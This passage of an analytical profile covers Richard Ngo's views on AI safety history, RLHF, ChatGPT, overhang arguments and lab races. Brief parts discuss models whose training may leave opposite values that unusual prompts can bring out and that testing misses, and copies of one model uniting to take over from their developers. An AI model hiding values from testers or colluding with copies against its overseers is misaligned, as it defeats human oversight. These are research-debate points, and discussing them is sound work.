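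One reviewer liked the question but thought Ngo had focused too much on AI, because people are confused about their own preferences and research also has to explain what humans want before anyone can align an AI with it. Ngo still considered the post underrated in retrospect. He has also told an old opponent, in an argument about whether to ostracise capabilities researchers, that the opponent had been "significantly closer to the correct position". But he thought they should both have asked first whether anyone could define who counted as a capabilities researcher.

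If even RLHF is hard to classify, it makes sense that Ngo wrote three months later that it was hard to contribute "in a robustly positive way".

### The talk before he resigned

The closest match to the farewell message is a talk Ngo gave at EA Global Boston, a conference for effective altruists. He told the audience he had just posted a thread on why it would probably be better if the Republicans won "this election", so the talk took place before the election on 5 November 2024, at least eight days before he resigned. He published the transcript the following March.

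Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, divides the history of EA and AI safety into three waves and pairs each with an outlook in ethics:

- From about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the basic ideas. This suited consequentialism, which judges actions by their results.
- Then they began founding organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team. Ngo thought they now also needed deontology, which holds people to rules such as not lying, because ambitious people can easily find reasons to deceive others a little.
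- In the third wave their actions affected the whole world, as with the launch of ChatGPT and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Politics has few clear rules, so Ngo wanted people to rely on virtue ethics, which is about having good character and doing the right things for the right reasons.

He argued that scale also changes what counts as success. A start-up that fails just goes bust, which isn't so bad. But people who shape AI regulation can do enormous harm, so "you really need to make sure the impact is positive." His cautionary example was environmentalism, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power and so causing climate change. He could imagine AI safety doing similar damage, for example through regulation that made it harder for AI companies to use safety techniques.

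Ngo also worried that AI safety would split along party lines, with Democrats mostly wanting central control over AI and Republicans wanting to decentralise it. His later bioweapons example is based on the same dilemma. He leaned towards decentralising but thought both sides were reasonable, and he wanted AI regulation to have checks and balances like those in the US Constitution. He said that perhaps half of the people in AI safety would be making things worse, "and we don't know which half". The warning about tribalism in his farewell message is consistent with these concerns.

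The LessWrong user Raemon agreed with much of the talk but objected that people who are told to be virtuous still don't know what to do. It matters which virtues they have, and Raemon thought environmentalism had lacked certain ones. Ngo did not reply. He had recommended truth-seeking in the talk, but a governance researcher could not decide which regulation to support from that alone. The farewell message has the same gap because it recommends no policy.

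Noosphere89, another commenter, doubted that AI safety advocates were on the same team as the rest of humanity. Noosphere89 thought advocates might have to restrict open-source AI or centralise AI development for people to survive, and should be ready to win a power struggle if necessary. Noosphere89 also blamed climate change mainly on fossil fuel companies. Another reader, who like Ngo was often critical of environmentalists, found his account of them too extreme to take seriously. Ngo said he had been provocative on purpose, but eventually agreed that presenting the example so strongly in a talk about AI was "probably a bit of an own goal".

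He conceded more about Musk, whom he had presented as a supporter of decentralised AI. A commenter replied that Musk and other wealthy technologists were exactly the people who would benefit from centralisation. Ngo agreed that he should have separated what they said from what they really wanted. He now thought it more accurate to say that they favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves. He still believed that part of Musk was sincere, but guessed that this part would lose "when push comes to shove".

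## What has he done and argued since?

Since leaving OpenAI, Ngo has worked independently on a theory of how agents work, published a book of short stories and begun a critical history of the alignment field. In the history he is much more open about OpenAI than he was in his farewell message.

### Research on agents

Besides wanting freedom from institutional pressure, Ngo thinks academia has split unhelpfully. He told Hsu that some fields hold their standards so rigidly that they can't discuss many interesting things, while others have abandoned the standards entirely. He wants the benefits of both, and thinks very few academic communities even try to be precise about the most interesting questions.

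His main project is in agent foundations. Ngo thinks an intelligent agent is better understood as many subagents that ally and conflict with each other, whereas economists and decision theorists usually treat an agent as a single thing with consistent preferences. In 2025 he posted a sketch of a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that would apply to the parts of a mind as well as to a whole person or a country.

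In one of his examples, conflict between two groups of people tends to drive them towards opposite poles. Ngo suspects that something similar could happen inside an AI model, where training towards some values may make the opposite values easier to evoke. If he is right, a developer could test the model's normal behaviour, conclude that the training had worked, and miss that an unusual prompt now brings out the opposite values.

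Ngo thinks standard game theory falls short here because it usually starts with a fixed list of players who already know what they want. In this example, the conflict changes what the players want, and an alliance can turn several players into one. He calls the analogy between groups and models loose. For now, it is a reason to run experiments rather than evidence about how models behave.

Ngo also writes fiction. *The Gentle Romance*, his first collection, came out in December 2025 and contains 22 science fiction stories about the psychological and social effects of advanced AI.

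### A history of the alignment field

In 2026 Ngo began *What just happened?*, a series on LessWrong about the previous decade of alignment research. He planned five posts and had published the first two by 24 August. The other three were to cover the recruitment of machine learning researchers, the fear that kept people from speaking out, especially at OpenAI, and how the field might repeat its mistakes.

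He argues that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but mostly did the opposite, while parts of it gained a lot of power. He calls this tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

In the first post, Ngo says the field at first treated alignment as a hard scientific problem. He thinks science advances when people develop new concepts that eventually replace the old way of seeing a subject, as Newton and Darwin did. But most alignment researchers, he says, now try to improve existing systems step by step. Agent foundations is the only part of the field he considers reliably good to promote.

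This is Ngo's own specialty, so the judgement deserves some suspicion. One commenter, who said that an early agent foundations paper credits him with its main result, doubted that the subject had much connection to the AIs companies are building now. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". In response to a similar doubt, Ngo said that the greatest theories often look impossibly simple until somebody finds them. That is true of physics, but it doesn't show whether intelligence has such a theory.

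Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected to the flattering picture of the early years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Dai thought this showed that people, including those Ngo admires, are bad at strategy. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agency rather than spend a lot of money on systems nobody understood.

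Ngo then describes how the field began courting prestigious people in Silicon Valley. Some of them took AI risk seriously enough to act, and Musk and Altman founded OpenAI. Ngo cites an email in which Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He calls this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and end up bringing it about faster.

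### Pragmatic alignment

Ngo makes his main accusation in the second post, *What just happened?* (2026). He uses "pragmatic alignment" to describe a way of working in which people justified research by its expected effects and almost never criticised anyone who misused such arguments.

He describes two problems that made each other worse. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, so a researcher who wants to work on something exciting can always imagine a future in which it helps. Money, prestige and social pressure inside AI companies make some of these futures seem more plausible than others. Other people could have corrected this, but Ngo thinks they were too afraid of criticising the powerful and too committed to assuming good faith.

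Ngo also criticises himself. While writing the post, he looked again at an old LessWrong post by Adam Shimi, which he cites on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found that he had strong-downvoted it, a vote that counts for more than an ordinary one. He thinks he did so because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He was "viscerally horrified" to see how sycophantic he had been. He also says he joined OpenAI in large part to be close to power, a motive missing from the practical reasons he gave in 2022.

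Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he says working that out would take "a level of large-scale consequentialist reasoning which I can't do reliably". He is confident that great power shouldn't go to people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend, or to communities that fail to hold them accountable.

With this caveat, Ngo doesn't have to prove that the world is worse off, but he still needs some idea of what would have happened without the field to say that it pushed the world in the wrong direction. One commenter similarly argued that the people Ngo criticises admitted that acceleration had downsides but thought other benefits outweighed them, so he can't show that they reasoned badly without asking how large the downsides were.

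Ngo replied that people fool themselves when they make such comparisons. He wants a norm of treating these arguments as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly opposing an employer. The commenter preferred that people try honestly to weigh the effects, even if they sometimes get it wrong. Ngo's norm would catch some self-deception, but it would also lead people to dismiss good arguments because of who made them.

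### From RLHF to ChatGPT

His main case study is OpenAI. Around 2018, several researchers proposed methods of scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. One was Paul Christiano of OpenAI, whose writing had persuaded much of the field to take current machine learning seriously. In practice he and his colleagues worked mostly on RLHF, as a first step. They moved from toy problems to language models and eventually produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

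Meanwhile Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the effort to build bigger models. One of his arguments was that safety researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Ngo understands that Christiano privately opposed the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there.

By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code, as Ngo understands it, along with techniques from InstructGPT. Someone who was on the team around then described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

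Another commenter, who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, remembered telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad. The comment supports Ngo's account of how people justified WebGPT and shows that some staff objected, though apparently only inside the company.

Christiano has since defended his work on RLHF. As Ngo quotes him, he thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning, which means training the model to copy examples of good conversations. Ngo is suspicious of this claim because OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had already received supervised training. If so, RLHF improved the answers more, in the raters' judgment, than a hundredfold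 increase in size did.

He seems to have misread the comparison. In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers made this claim about the ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training. The chart Ngo cites includes a supervised model of the same size because the researchers scored all the others against it. InstructGPT went through supervised training before RLHF, so comparing it with the ordinary GPT-3 mixes the effects of the two. The researchers did find that RLHF improved on supervised training when the models were the same size. This supports Ngo's broader view that RLHF mattered, but the hundredfold figure doesn't measure how much it added.

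Beth Barnes, another researcher, raised the separate problem that the model had probably overfitted to its raters' tastes, since OpenAI had trained it to please them. Ngo first thought this made little difference, then conceded in the comments that it could plausibly bring the number "a long way down". He still thought Christiano should have discussed the result in his defence and, if he no longer believed it, explained why.

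Ngo also pointed to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He said it had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". This is some evidence that RLHF helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for ordinary people to use, though the two products differed in other ways.

The best defence of Christiano came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Marks thought it made sense to study the simplest method before the more complicated ones. If researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to a method in which AIs debate each other, they couldn't have told whether the debate was helping or just the human feedback. Ngo answered that researchers shouldn't focus so much on whether a method works, because the answer is only a yes or a no. He would rather they tried to explain surprising things about how models learn.

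Two other corrections affect how far to trust Ngo's reading of people's motives. He had written that Amodei wouldn't hold back even a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. Commenters said that OpenAI had held the paper for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and retracted the claim. Somebody also pointed out that even Yudkowsky had praised an early RLHF paper at the time. That paper was actually a later one on summarising text, and Yudkowsky mainly liked that its researchers had measured where their method failed. Ngo still said the example moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight".

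### The overhang argument

People also defended faster progress by appealing to an "overhang". If computer chips keep improving while nobody works on better AI methods, whoever later develops those methods can use all those chips at once, and AI may improve too suddenly for anyone to respond. Progress now would make that later jump smaller. Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. He thought it much better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can rise faster.

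In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects to the overhang argument because progress usually builds on itself, so doing things earlier lets people do more later. The argument works only if something else holds AI back in the meantime. But different groups in the field found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each assuming that some other bottleneck would remain. Chips were the last good candidate for that bottleneck, but then AI companies started spending so much that, by a figure Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

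He adds that many of the same people now take seriously the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If that happens, he says, the work that people justified as reducing the hardware overhang will have brought the danger closer.

A defender of the argument thought Ngo had misunderstood it. Everyone agreed that working faster would bring powerful AI sooner, but supporters hoped that progress would then be slower at the most dangerous stage, because fewer chips would exist. People would then have longer to study dangerous systems before somebody built worse ones. The same reasoning applies to a software-only singularity.

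This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence. But whether the trade was worthwhile depends on timing. Another commenter thought the timing was about as bad as possible, because AI may start improving itself just as spending on hardware is growing fastest. Even Marks, who defended RLHF, said the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

Ngo had heard Altman make the argument in person in 2022 or 2023. He did not fully accept that Altman had been lying about his motives until Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware that was supposedly dangerous to accumulate.

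### Could the field have done anything else?

Several readers thought Ngo was asking for something unrealistic. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, said nobody gets credit for harm they avoid. In early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, and decided not to publish them. It later had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

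Kulveit also pointed out that Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became well known because he joined OpenAI and then left. Somebody with even better judgement might never have joined, and few people would have noticed. Kulveit thought this partly applied to Ngo, who owes some of his audience and financial freedom to DeepMind and OpenAI.

Ngo agreed that this should make people more sceptical of him. In the same discussion he told another reader not to give him much credit for leaving OpenAI, because "the main catalyst was Miles' team dissolving". He could have stayed, but with much less research freedom. This is his plainest explanation of the decision, though he gave it nearly two years later. He thought he deserved more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020, when he had less money and prestige.

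Another objection was that the safety community never had the power Ngo ascribes to it. One commenter listed the internal battles at OpenAI, including the failed attempt to fire Altman and the end of the Superalignment team, and counted only two that the safety side had won. A more principled community might also have lost the rest. Another reader estimated that the field had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, since other companies were already scaling their models.

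Others wanted the field to persuade politicians, investors and insurers to act. They thought better norms among researchers would achieve little otherwise, and that the field now had its best chance to persuade them. They suggested learning from people who had regulated nuclear power and biotechnology.

Ngo partly answers this in his replies to other readers. He objects to people who care about alignment gaining power only when they do so under false pretences and without enough integrity. He no longer expects to change the whole community, which he thinks has lost the ability to steer itself, and hopes instead to persuade a few independent people. He cites how much of the AI industry grew out of the early rationalists' ideas as evidence that small groups can matter. But such influence is hard to direct, as his own history shows, and it may have little effect on the laws governments are writing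 now.

### Successive labs and a pause

Ngo had told Hsu that each new AI company claimed to care more about safety and was also better at building AGI. In the second post of *What just happened?*, he describes some of the people and projects behind this pattern. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper was about making a general assistant helpful, honest and harmless, but no such assistant existed yet, so the company built one. Ngo finds it absurd to describe this as tackling alignment directly.

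Ngo thinks Amodei overlooks that, by racing on OpenAI's behalf, he helped create the problem he now says Anthropic must race to solve. Ngo does credit Anthropic for not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT. Some readers were less sure that this restraint had helped, because an earlier release might have given Anthropic the public influence that OpenAI gained instead.

Marks described the plan that many people at these companies now have, which is to build each generation of AI safely enough that it can help make the next one safe. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close an AI is to taking over, so the plan may seem to work until it fails. He compared developers to the British governors of India, who were vastly outnumbered and kept control only while the Indians stayed divided. Copies of one model, with the same trained personality, might unite much more easily. The comparison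 resembles his theory of subagents, since the danger comes from an alliance rather than any single system.

Ngo gives qualified support to a pause in AI development. He is more excited about the campaigners for a pause than about the rest of the alignment community, mainly because they have the courage to oppose AI companies. He also doubts the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a pause now would use up political will that would do more good later. But in the first post of *What just happened?* he warns that a pause, though it "could be extremely good", could easily take a very bad form.

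He later explained that politicians might pass a "pause" that in practice let only the military, one party or the president's favourite company develop AI. A volunteer with the campaign group PauseAI replied that it had always asked for international limits on computing power, with checks and enforcement, and had tried not to favour any party or country. That reply doesn't settle Ngo's doubt about whether the campaigners could keep a bill from being subverted. The only outcome in AI governance that he considers reliable enough to plan towards is justified trust between key actors, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China.
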